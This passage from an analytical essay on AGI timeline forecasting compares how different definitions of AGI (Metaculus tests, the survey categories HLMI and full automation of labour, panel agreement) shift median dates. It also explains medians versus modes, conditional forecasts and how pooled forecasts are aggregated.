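The two versions contain the same beliefs about AI, but the first gives a 22% chance of AGI this century and the second a 46% chance. Martin also included a small chance of a disaster that wrecks humanity's ability to invent things. Pace's second forecast gave a 15% chance of either a stable state without AGI or a catastrophe, such as a collapse, that stops the research. Other participants did not mention catastrophes, so their open tails may be smaller because they were more hopeful or because their forecasts assumed no catastrophe would happen.

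### The dispute over vague questions

Ngo knew that people had answered different questions, and in *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* she wrote that "Vaguely defining the question worked surprisingly well". Because participants could use the interpretation they preferred, the thread showed how many interpretations there were and which disagreements came from them. As a next step, she suggested reaching more consensus on the most productive interpretation.

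A commenter in the thread had criticised the question as much less specific than one on Metaculus, quoting an essay on the virtue of precision. If a quantity is 42, then "between 1 and 100" and "between 40 and 50" are both correct, but the narrower statement is more useful and is tested more strictly. This argument is about precise answers, although the commenter was complaining about the question. In the thread, even a very precise answer cannot be tested, because nobody has said what would count as AGI.

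In reply, one reader agreed in general but argued that making forecasting easier is just as good a goal. People can answer an underdefined question with the beliefs they already have, while a highly specific one may keep them from forecasting at all. Defining the question also builds in assumptions, which can close off discussion of why people define AGI the way they do. The reader thought at least as much of the value of public forecasts comes from discussion and feedback as from precision.

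This is persuasive as an argument about discussion. Dettmers would have had little to say about silly mistakes if the organisers had given him a list of tests, and the difference between his two answers is among the more informative parts of the thread. But the benefit depends on participants stating their interpretation, and several did not.

The reply also suggested that easier questions might make aggregate forecasts more accurate in the long run, which is harder to accept. More forecasters reduce the random error in a pool. But if each uses their own definition, a larger crowd only gives a better estimate of the mixture Σ W_d F_d(t), which is still not a forecast of one event. W_d is now the share of participants who used definition d.

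The critics were mostly concerned with the numbers. A commenter under Ngo's post agreed strongly that people needed a common interpretation and did not think the aggregate meaningful without one. They listed three things AGI could mean:

- a collection of AI services that can replace most menial jobs with a success rate above 50%;
- a system that can do any one of the majority of current jobs after direct training and supervision costing less than $10 million;
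- a system that does everything any human can do, at least as well, without direct training and at no marginal cost.

Martin would have classed the first of these as a world that never developed AGI.

Another critic in the original thread did not see why the date on which somebody switches on an AGI mattered. They cared about AI speeding up technological, economic and scientific progress, so they proposed asking when real economic growth would reach at least 30% a year worldwide. A question like this would have made the curves comparable and eventually checkable, but not reliable. A commenter under Ngo's post cited a Metaculus forecast of transformative economic growth with a median of 2093, and noted that it had changed to 2189 within about a week.

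Measurable events are also imperfect stand-ins for what people care about. In a debate between Erdil and another researcher, the event was US economic growth above 5% a year, which Erdil did not expect before about 2055 to 2060. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* adds that the growth would "presumably" come from the widespread adoption of AGI. This has to be presumed because growth can also pass 5% in the rebound from a recession. Similarly, Habryka guessed that for most people, both events asked about in the 2023 dialogue were further off than whatever they meant by their "timelines".

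Nuño Sempere had said in the thread that specific definitions of "human level" were among the things that would change his forecast. Three years later, Sempere (2023) argued in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that forecasting seems to work best with clear definitions, and that AI is a somewhat bad fit for it because such definitions take a lot of work to write.

Whether a forecast needs a precise definition depends on what the forecast is for. Holding somebody to a prediction requires one. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines Anthropic's loose prediction of "powerful AI" more precisely, so that events can prove it true or false. The author gives the prediction, defined this way, a chance of about 6%. Other readers could use a weaker definition and get a much higher probability, so it helps if forecasters supply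 the definition themselves.

A looser event may be the right one to forecast for personal planning. In a discussion of *broad timelines*, a post on the EA Forum, one participant objected to vague milestones such as half of all people being "permanently unemployable", because nobody could say how this differs from ordinary unemployment. They warned that such milestones become less useful as they get closer. The other participant accepted that the milestones were vague and might not be reached at the same time, but knew of no crisp definition that would serve the same purpose, which was to work out how long they had to influence how AI turns out. One person can plan around such a date without defining it for anyone else, but an organiser who averages it with other people's dates needs to know that they all had the same deadline in mind.

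## Fixed definitions of AGI and how far their dates differ

Before anyone forecasts, an organiser can define AGI by writing resolution criteria, the conditions that decide when a question counts as answered. Metaculus did this for its two main AGI questions. In October 2026, their median forecasts were September 2027 and November 2030. Surveys and panels with other written definitions have produced medians as late as 2116, and a harder definition does not always get a later date.

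### Metaculus's two sets of tests

The older question opened in January 2020. In its first version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, AGI meant a single unified software system that can

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, which was meant for a program that judges cannot tell from a person in conversation;
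- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam, working from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 of its rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

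"Unified" means that the system can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress while it plays a game. A chatbot bundled with a separate game-playing program would not qualify.

The criteria came with a remark that a typical college-educated person could easily do all four things, and that the bar was arguably somewhat lower than in a related question about human-machine parity. The original title nevertheless used the term AGI, and Metaculus later changed it to *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Metaculus also seems to have relaxed one condition. The first version allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, a limit that a model trained on much of the internet could hardly meet, and later quotations of the criteria omit it.

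The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened in August 2020, the same month as the LessWrong thread. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, reproduces its criteria in a question of the same title. The tasks need only be ones that "at least some humans" can complete. The Turing test lasts two hours, participants can send text, images and audio, and judges have instructions to ask hard questions. Longterm Wiki's summary of an analysis of these forecasts lists the other requirements: a robotics task, in which the system has to assemble something, and two benchmarks, MMLU (an exam covering many academic and professional subjects) and APPS (a collection of programming problems).

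Each question resolves only when a single system meets all four conditions. The probability that it resolves by a given date therefore can't be higher than the probability that the least likely condition is met by then. Suppose each condition has a 90% chance of being met by 2030. If the same advances drive all four, the question could have a nearly 90% chance of resolving by then. If the conditions are independent, the chance is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If three are certain to be met but the fourth has a 30% chance, the question also has a 30% chance.

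The stronger question includes neither the SAT nor Montezuma's Revenge, so it could in principle resolve before the weaker one.

### The title and the fine print

The most common complaint about these questions is that people quote the titles and ignore the criteria. One EA Forum writer reported that Metaculus forecasters expected AI to surpass humans at all relevant tasks in 2042. When a commenter asked how that followed from the criteria, the writer replied that they had thought this was what AGI meant.

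Forecasters may make the same mistake. Another commenter pointed out that nobody knows what proportion of them have read the fine print. If a third of the weight comes from people answering the question's title alone, the aggregate mixes forecasts of two events, as in the LessWrong thread, but the written definition makes the problem harder to notice.

One reasonable reply is that regular Metaculus users are used to checking how a question's criteria depart from its intent, and that they earn points according to the criteria. But both questions can stay open until the end of the 2190s, so a careless forecaster may not face a penalty for a long time.

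One reply to an EA Forum poll shows how reading the definition of AGI can change a forecast. The poll asked participants to rate the claim that AGI by 2028 was more likely than not, using the weaker Metaculus question as the definition. *Bioweapons are an existential risk*, a page that collects some of the replies, includes one from a respondent who put the chance at about 40%, then admitted to having looked only at the poll questions. They had been thinking of AI that can do pretty much any intellectual task an average human can. For "weakly general AI", they thought 50% was fair, "maybe even higher". Reading the definition raised this person's estimate by at least ten percentage points, though one respondent isn't enough to estimate the average effect.

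People disagree about whether passing these tests would amount to AGI. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, bettors gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would not feel comfortable calling the system that resolves the stronger question AGI, though very few people had traded in it. Four scholars at UC San Diego take nearly the opposite view. Johnson reports for the University of California that they argue current language models are already AGI by reasonable standards, which do not require a robot.

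### How the medians moved

In early 2020, forecasters put the weaker question's date around 2050. By 2023 they had moved it up to January 2026, according to The Decoder. The date then began to move later.

| Date of the forecast | Median, weakly general AI | Median, first general AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 31, 2025 | April 19, 2027 | – |
| October 30, 2025 | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 20, 2026 | June 23, 2028 | February 2033 |
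| Late July 2026 | August 23, 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 26, 2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median for the weaker question moved sixteen months later, although AI models were improving quickly. The median for an event that has not happened tends to move later because time passes, so this shift does not by itself show that forecasters had become more sceptical or more focused on the question's formal requirements than on AI progress.

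The August 2025 Metaculus forecast shows how large this effect can be. It gave a 25% chance by January 9, 2026, 50% by April 19, 2027 and 75% by June 5, 2030. If we spread the probability evenly between those dates, about 36% of it fell before late July 2026. Someone who learned only that nothing had qualified by then would drop that 36% and scale up the rest. Their new median would be the date when the original forecast reaches 68% (36% plus half of the remaining 64%), which is in mid-2029.

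The actual median in July 2026 was August 2028, most of a year earlier. On this calculation, other news during those eleven months moved the forecast earlier, but the passage of time moved it later by a larger amount. Forecasters on the stronger question had put little probability on dates that had since passed, since the lower quartile in October 2025 was three years away. The median on that question moved eight months earlier between October 2025 and July 2026, which is consistent with news having moved forecasts earlier.

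By October 26, the Metaculus median for the weaker question was almost a year earlier than it had been in July, and the median for the stronger question was about two years earlier. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The gap between the two medians had narrowed from five years and eight months in October 2025 to three years and two months.

### A capability, or the day somebody runs the test

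Neither question had resolved by October 26, more than seven weeks after that release began. The weaker one can stay open even if a sufficiently capable system exists, because it resolves only when someone demonstrates a system that meets the criteria or when a system's developers state confidently and credibly that it can. If people contest the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. A laboratory with a frontier model has little to gain from testing it on a forty-year-old Atari game, and nobody else is obliged to do so.

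Write C for the date on which a single system could first pass all four tests, and L for the delay before the date that the rules record. The question then asks about

T = C + L

A forecaster can give a late date because C is late or because L is long, and the curve looks the same either way.

The rules do limit L. The date that counts is the first day on which "the system (subsequently judged to satisfy the criteria)" and its capabilities were publicly described, not the day of the ruling. If somebody showed in 2028 that a model from 2026 could pass, the answer might still be 2026, depending on which capabilities the description has to mention. A press release about a model's general abilities may or may not count as describing its ability to explore 24 rooms.

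Many people who wrote about the question seem to have been thinking about particular tests. In 2025, whybyfire's *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* described the question as "resolved in spirit" but still open because of Montezuma's Revenge. The author had tested games on Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a computer, and found that it struggled with spatial relationships, so for this author the game was a real gap in ability as well as a formality. One bettor in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bought "no" shares because of the game and the "unified system" clause. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Ethan Mollick shared an argument that only the Atari game remained, since GPT-4.5 had met the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT. Those tests were met by three different models, although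 a newer one could presumably do everything the older ones did.

The Turing test may be less settled than that argument assumes. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls it the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only adversarial one. In March 2025, judges at UC San Diego took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. But Metaculus's administrators had concluded that the criterion requires an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, noting that judges in past Loebner contests gave the chatbots Winograd schemas. A result with ordinary judges might not satisfy them.

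Other evidence suggests that forecasters weren't thinking of the four tests. Metaculus lets members list "key factors" that might change a forecast and vote on them. On October 30, 2025, the five at the top of the question, written by the member Anthony (2020), included reliable agents, power-grid delays and contracts for computing power. None mentioned any of the tests. But the two with the most votes were a Chinese war over Taiwan, with 27, and an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna, with 22, so the list is weak evidence of what serious forecasters had in mind.

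Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) asked about learning the game in under 30 minutes, which sounds far harder than the 100 hours allowed for weakly general AI. In November 2025 its estimate was April 29, 2026, and the median for weakly general AI was about a year and a half later. If both crowds had the same beliefs, most of the wait for weakly general AI must have been for a system that combined this ability with the others, for the Turing test, or for somebody to carry out the demonstration, rather than for an AI able to learn the game. However, only 62 people had answered the question about the game, and they may have been more optimistic.

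GPT-6 Astra makes it more plausible that a model could have the required ability without having demonstrated it. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. A model that learns unfamiliar games this efficiently might well learn the older game named in the criterion, but the criterion requires real-time play of that particular game, and success at other games does not meet it.

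On October 26, 2026, the question on weakly general AI was still open, but its lower quartile was September 23, 2026, so a quarter of the pooled probability was on dates more than a month past. Some forecasters may think that an existing system, such as Astra, will eventually be found to have qualified. Some of the probability may also come from outdated forecasts. Metaculus limits their effect by weighting recent forecasts more heavily. The newest 84 of 1,800 forecasts would carry about 64% of the weight, but even those could include many from early September. If the first explanation accounts for much of the probability on past dates, some forecasters are already treating C as past.

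For the stronger question, robotics probably causes more of the delay. The analysis that Longterm Wiki summarises found AI closest to passing the language and reasoning tests, and furthest behind in robotics and coding. That analysis was done when the median was mid-2030, and AI coding has since improved a great deal. It also warned that a system could pass all the benchmarks without acting independently enough to replace human workers. A forecaster who expects AI to transform office work long before it can build physical objects should give this question a later date than the title suggests, or an earlier date if they expect the reverse.

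### Every task, or every occupation

Surveys of AI researchers have produced the largest known effect of a definition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The survey randomly assigned each researcher one of two questions about human-level performance. One was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task. The other was about full automation of labour, which AI Impacts defines as the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

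| Event | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2027 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | 2037 | 2116 |

The 50% dates are 69 years apart, and in the 2022 survey they were more than a century apart. Because respondents were assigned a question at random, a difference in optimism between the two groups does not explain the gap.

The order of the dates is also the wrong way round. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply could do any occupation too. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, or at most slightly later if an occupation is more than the sum of its tasks. In symbols, a coherent forecaster should have

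F(t) for full automation ≥ F(t) for HLMI

in nearly every year. In the survey, HLMI reaches 50% in 2047. If the curve for full automation rises in a straight line between its two dates, it stands at only 15% in that year.

The survey paper gives no firm explanation, but several are plausible. The word "occupation" may suggest licences, trade unions and customers who want to deal with a person, even though the definition concerns machines that *could be built*. Some people may think of jobs, such as priest or athlete, in which being human is part of the work. The preceding questions also differed. People who got the occupation version first had to date the automation of several particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and concrete cases can remind respondents how much is left to do. Finally, a date 93 years away depends heavily on the tail of the fitted curves, because the fixed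 years given to some respondents were all much nearer.

Whichever explanation is right, the headline figure for "what AI researchers think" depends on which question a writer quotes. A reanalysis by AI Impacts found that the HLMI figures have received far more coverage, and its author combined both sets of answers in one estimate to avoid using them selectively. Pooling different definitions was hard to defend in the LessWrong thread, but it is more defensible here because the two events are nearly the same and the two groups had the same range of beliefs. Most of the gap therefore presumably comes from how people respond to the wording. But if so, there is no particular reason to think the average is right either, since one group may have thought about the problem properly while the other didn't.

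Definitions also change as writers repeat the figures. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites the 69-year gap as an example of framing, but defines HLMI as Müller and Bostrom had a decade earlier. Their definition covers only most professions and is much easier to satisfy. A reader who relied on the review would think the two questions differed greatly in difficulty, and so would not see why the gap is strange.

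The latest round, published in September 2026, moved the HLMI date five years earlier, to 2042. That change reflects real developments, but it is only about a fourteenth as large as the gap in 2023 between the dates obtained by asking about tasks and by asking about occupations.

### A panel whose members will decide

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with good track records. The panel answered a question about AGI between April 20 and May 11, 2026. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), an article on the Korean site Prism Agenda, summarises the definition as AI that outperforms a top-10% professional at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human.

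This definition is far more demanding than Metaculus's tests. It also requires more ability than most definitions, since "better than human workers" need not mean better than the best tenth of them. But it leaves out physical work and allows the AI to cost more than a person, whereas HLMI has to do everything and cost less.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists forecast whether most of the panel will agree that AGI has arrived, with no list of tests to decide it. The median forecast was an 80% chance that this happens before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

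Judgement by a panel avoids the problem with Montezuma's Revenge, because future panelists can use whatever evidence is good at the time and ignore tests that have become irrelevant. The institute's 2022 tournament, the XPT, had used a simpler version, in which people forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. But with either method, people must forecast an opinion. If panelists become harder to impress as AI improves, they will agree that AGI exists later than today's panelists would have. If the term AGI becomes less interesting, they may stop caring about the question or agree sooner.

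Forecasts of this kind are also easy to misreport, as happened with an earlier LEAP question about which of several scenarios would best describe AI in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented the answers as ordinary probabilities. After readers criticized this, it corrected the wording, and its *Introducing LEAP* now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the "rapid" scenario.

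An expected share of 23% is compatible with very different beliefs. One expert might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, so the probability that a majority chooses it is zero. Another might see a 23% chance that progress is so obviously rapid that every panelist chooses that scenario, and a 77% chance that none does, so the probability of a majority is 23%. The AGI question avoids this ambiguity by asking for the probability that most panelists agree, but that still isn't the probability that a particular machine exists.

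### The same definition, different dates

Changing the definition of AGI can move a median forecast by decades, but forecasters who share a definition can also differ by decades. In a 2023 dialogue about when AI could automate remote jobs, for example, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave medians of 4, 13 and 40 years away.

Forecasts split similarly in 2026 over definitions that were close but not identical. The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, forecasts several milestones, including a "superhuman AI researcher", which can take over AI research, and a "top-expert-dominating AI", which can automate all white-collar work. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that each of the project's forecasters expected the first in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and gave the second a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The second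 milestone is at least roughly as demanding as the institute's definition of AGI, for which the expert panel's median was 2050.

Part of that gap arises because the forecasts were made at different times. The panel answered in spring, before Astra and before a report in which METR, a research organisation, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project said his median for the superhuman AI researcher had moved from around 2030 to 2027, and the METR report was the largest single influence on the team's update. Three years is a large revision for a few months, but far too small to close a gap of more than twenty years. Most of the rest must be disagreement about AI, such as whether automated research will accelerate progress as strongly as the project expects.

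Samotsvety's 2023 update defined AGI by an adversarial Turing test. The group forecast when developers would have a system that can pass against a top-5% human with access to experts on various topics, who is much harder to match than an ordinary person. The group's average median was 2041. Metaculus also asked about an adversarial test, in *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* There, the AI passes if at least half the judges find it more human than at least a fifth of the human participants, so it only has to seem more human than the least convincing of them. The median was December 2028 when 171 people had forecast.

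Some forecasters still publish a date for AGI without defining it. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions for the following year with "AGI 2027", and Lee points out that the report gives no criteria for it. Benaich grades his predictions every year, and when one has several conditions he requires all of them, but this one has none. By the definitions in the table below, 2027 could be about right or nearly ninety years too early. The table's forecasts date from different years, so neighbouring rows can differ because of news as well as wording.

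| Definition | Who forecast | When asked | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | November 2026 | 2027 |
| Weakly general AI: four tests | Metaculus, about 1,800 people | October 2026 | September 2027 |
| First general AI: harder tests, with robotics | Metaculus, about 1,900 people | October 2026 | November 2030 |
| AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs | Kokotajlo | November 2023 | About 2027 |
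| The same | Cotra | November 2023 | About 2036 |
| The same | Erdil | November 2023 | About 2063 |
| Adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human with expert help | Samotsvety | January 2023 | 2041 |
| HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | AI Impacts' survey | December 2024 | 2042 |
| The same | AI Impacts' survey | 2023 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour: every occupation | AI Impacts' survey | 2023 | 2116 |
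| Better than top-10% professionals at non-physical work, by panel agreement | LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| The same | LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |

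## Reading an aggregate, and building one that keeps definitions apart

A published AGI date can mislead even when the definition of AGI is clear. "2031" may be a median, a most likely year or the early end of a range, and it may be conditional on AGI arriving at all. Better labels solve part of this problem, but an organiser can solve more of it by asking each forecaster about several events and pooling the answers for each event separately.

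### What "two years" can mean

People who say AGI is two years away rarely say which point on their distribution they mean. Koby Lewis raised this in *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* (LessWrong, April 2026). According to an automated summary, PulseAugur's *AI experts clarify AGI timeline definitions, favoring median over mean*, Lewis argues that the median or another percentile is more common and practical than the mean.

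In 2020, the invented forecaster A from the earlier examples could truthfully have given several answers about when AGI would arrive. A's 10% date was two and a half years away, the 25% date about six years and the median fourteen. Someone who wants others to prepare for early AGI might quote the 10% date, and someone planning a career might quote the median.

A has no mean date if any of the 15% for "after 2100 or never" is on "never". If all of it were on dates after 2100, the mean would still depend heavily on which dates. It would be late 2052 if the whole 15% were on 2150, and 2180 if it were on the year 3000. Averaging only the dates up to 2100 gives 2035 for A, but that figure assumes AGI arrives by 2100.

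Public claims often mix these quantities. A discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in 2023 that AI resembling a generally well-educated human in an hour's conversation "could happen in two or three years". In 2025 he expected more capable AI "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and almost certainly by 2030. Neither statement gives a median, because "could" and "possibly" fit almost any probability and "almost certainly" describes a high percentile.

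The best-documented confusion between a median and a mode concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they described what they thought most likely, though "we could debate about whether that means the median or the mode". Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team began the first draft in January 2024. By publication his median was 2028, and 2027 was only his mode, the year he thought most likely.

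When newspapers later reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast, several of them compared his old most likely year, 2027, with a new median or with a model's output, as AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* pointed out in January 2026. His median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years if 2028 is counted as mid-2028, as the project does. Measuring from 2027 instead adds a year that doesn't reflect any change in his view.

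The project's website showed the date its model gives when every parameter is set to its median. That date can differ from both the median and the most likely date for AGI. Suppose AGI needs two independent breakthroughs, each with a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. Setting both to their medians gives AGI in 2040, but the chance that both arrive by then is only 25%.

Readers can be misled if they compare the mode of one forecast with the median of another. One reader asked the AI Futures Project why it expected AGI before a superhuman coder, an AI that outperforms human programmers. The project's table gave AGI's most likely year as 2029 for Kokotajlo and 2028 for Lifland, and their medians for the superhuman coder as 2030 and 2033. The project replied that the AGI dates were modes and the superhuman coder dates were medians. The choice of statistic also changes which forecaster seems to expect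 AGI sooner. Lifland's mode for AGI was a year earlier than Kokotajlo's, but his median, January 2035, was four years later than Kokotajlo's.

Probabilities for whole periods are harder to misread. Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 implied a 28% chance that AI would first match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks during the current US presidential term, a 35% chance during the next term, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later or never.

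### When a date assumes that AGI arrives

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave 2050 as its median date for AGI, assuming AGI comes before 2100, and gave an 80% chance that it does. For a single forecaster with these beliefs, the probability of AGI by 2050 is

P(T ≤ 2050) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

The unconditional median is therefore later than 2050. It is the date at which the conditional curve reaches 0.50/0.80, or 62.5%.

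The gap can be much larger. C, the sceptic among the invented forecasters, gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2100 and so has no median on the scale. But C's curve reaches 20%, half of that total, in 2065, so C's conditional median is 2065. A headline that "C expects AGI in 2065" would be badly wrong, because C thinks AGI probably won't come this century.

For a panel, the 40% is only approximate, because the median of a set of products need not be the product of the medians. Three panelists are enough to show this:

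| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | AGI by 2050, if before 2100 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Second | 80% | 40% | 32% |
| Third | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 32% |

Multiplying the two published medians gives 40%, but the panel's median probability for 2050 is 32%. Readers can't calculate that median without the individual answers, so a panel that reports conditional dates should also compute each member's unconditional probabilities and publish their median.

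### What moves an aggregate besides news about AI

A pool's median can move when people join or leave, even if nobody changes their mind. The linear pool of A, B and C has its median in 2057. If C leaves, the median moves to late 2041. If C stays and a fourth person joins who agrees with A, it moves to 2047.

The people who join are not a random sample. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* expects people with short timelines to be over-represented among those who study AI safety. Lifland used to correct for this. In 2021, when his median was about 2060, he assumed that people interested in AI safety tend to be biased towards short timelines. An organiser can separate the two causes of movement by also reporting the change among people who answered both rounds.

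Changing the criteria has a similar effect. In 2026 the AI Futures Project replaced the superhuman coder milestone with the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The comments on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* describe the new milestone as somewhat weaker. Lifland's median was 2033 for the old milestone and early 2032 for the new one, so a reader who missed the switch would think his forecast had moved about a year earlier.

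A change in how forecasters measure progress is harder to classify. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was a faster trend in a new version of METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, as he now estimates, it reaches one year about six months before it reaches three. On that rough calculation, a third of the shift came from his view of what the milestone requires rather than how fast AI was improving.

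Old forecasts miss later news, which may leave the median too late. They also keep probability on dates that have already passed, which pushes it too early.

The passage of time also moves a median later, as it did for Metaculus's weaker AGI question. For a forecaster who has learned only that AGI has not arrived by year s, the updated probability is

P(T ≤ t | T > s) = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

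Suppose it is 2030 and AGI has not arrived. A had given it a 40% chance by then, so 60% is left. A's probability for 2040 is now (65 − 40)/60, or 42%, down from 65%. The new median is the date at which the old curve reaches 70%, which is 2045. A's median wait was fourteen years in 2020 and is fifteen years in 2030. B's median moves by only five years, from 2050 to 2055, because B had put little probability on the 2020s.

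The organiser of a pool also has to decide whether to apply the formula to each person's forecast or to the pool. If A, B and C each update and the organiser combines their new curves with equal weights, the median is 2067. If the organiser applies the formula to the old pool, the median is 2071. The second method also changes the weights. It cuts A's share from 33% to 24%, because A gave the highest probability to something that did not happen, and raises C's to 40%. That is correct if each weight is the probability that the person's curve is right. Equal weights make more sense if they only mean that everyone counts the same.

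The AI Futures Project expects its uncertainty about when an Automated Coder will arrive to shrink over a typical year. But if the year's evidence points to longer timelines, that uncertainty may grow, because the probability spreads over more years in the right tail.

### Asking each person about several events

Once different definitions are in one pool, nobody can separate them again from the pooled curve alone. The organiser therefore has to separate them at the start, by asking every forecaster to date each event:

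F_d(t) = Σ wᵢ F_{i,d}(t)

Here F_{i,d} is forecaster i's curve for event d. The result is one aggregate per event, and each can turn out right or wrong by itself.

The answers also check one another. If a harder event H cannot happen without an easier event E, then in every year

F_H(t) ≤ F_E(t)

If every forecaster respects this rule and has the same weight for both events, the linear pools respect it too. The pools can break it when different people answer different questions. Suppose A answers only the harder question and gives 75% by 2050, while C answers only the easier one and gives 12%. Neither has contradicted themselves, but the aggregates make the harder event more likely than the easier one, which is impossible.

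Random assignment, which AI Impacts used, removes most of that bias in a large survey. But it can't show whether any single respondent is inconsistent, so it left the 69-year gap between tasks and occupations unexplained. If the same people had answered both questions, the organisers could have shown them their two curves and asked which one they wanted to change.

Software could enforce the rule automatically in many ways. In the AI Impacts survey, the probability by 2047 was 50% for HLMI and roughly 15% for full automation of labour, so the software could lower the first to 15% or raise the second to 50%. Either change would make the forecasts consistent, but the two lead to very different conclusions.

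The rule covers cumulative probabilities and percentiles, but not most likely dates. Suppose there is a 20% chance that both events happen in 2028, and a 25% chance that the easier one happens in 2030 and the harder one follows sometime in the next thirty years. If no other year is as likely for either event, the most likely year is 2030 for the easier event and 2028 for the harder one.

A useful set of events includes some that matter for decisions and some that people can easily forecast and recognise, since few events do both. HLMI, where machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, is fairly clearly defined, but much of what worries people about AI could happen before it. Earlier milestones, their order and the gaps between them may be more useful for planning. It also helps if an event depends only on what the AI can do, since economic effects also depend on laws and customers.

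The instructions have to settle some other points that forecasters otherwise decide for themselves:

- whether to assume that no catastrophe happens before the event;
- whether to give their own impression or an all-things-considered view;
- whether to date the event itself or the time when it becomes possible;
- whether to assume that nobody slows AI progress down because of safety concerns.

The last point can greatly change the forecast of someone who thinks AGI is close and a pause is likely. Two such people could agree about the technology and the politics and still give medians years apart because only one of them accounted for the pause.

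### Linking two events with a lag

Asking for a full curve for every event is a lot of work. An alternative is to ask for one curve and for the lag between that event and the next. If the lag does not depend on when the easier event happens, then

F_H(t) = Σ P(T_E = s) × G(t − s)

where the sum runs over all years s up to t and G(x) is the probability that the lag is at most x years. Because a lag cannot be negative, the curves always respect the ordering rule.

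If the lag is exactly ten years, the whole curve shifts later by ten years. If A's curve describes the easier event, its 40% by 2030 becomes 40% by 2040 for the harder one. An uncertain lag also changes the curve's shape.

| Event | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier event, on A's curve | 40% | 65% | 75% | 2034 |
| Harder event, lag of ten years | 0% | 40% | 65% | 2044 |
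| Harder event, lag of 0 or 20 years, equally likely | 20% | 32.5% | 57.5% | 2047 |
| Harder event, no lag if the easier one comes by 2034, otherwise 20 years | 40% | 50% | 50% | 2034 |

The second and third rows have the same average lag, but the uncertain lag gives the harder event a 20% chance by 2030 and a later median. Adding an average lag to a median is therefore only a rough shortcut. In the last row, the lag depends on the date. Something like this is plausible for AI, because the AI Futures Project expects computing power and human labour to grow more slowly in later years, so further progress would take longer if the first milestone came late.

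People who combine a date with a lag often leave out some of the possible paths. *My AI Opinions* defines a "diffusion gap" as the time from when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when it actually does half of them, and it gives the first event a 25% chance by 2027. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten combined its estimates into a 1/16 chance of the second event by 2030, apparently by multiplying together 1/4 for the first event coming by 2027 and 1/4 for a short lag. If the date and the lag are independent, 1/16 is too low, because it omits the cases where the first event comes in 2028 or 2029 and AI spreads even faster.

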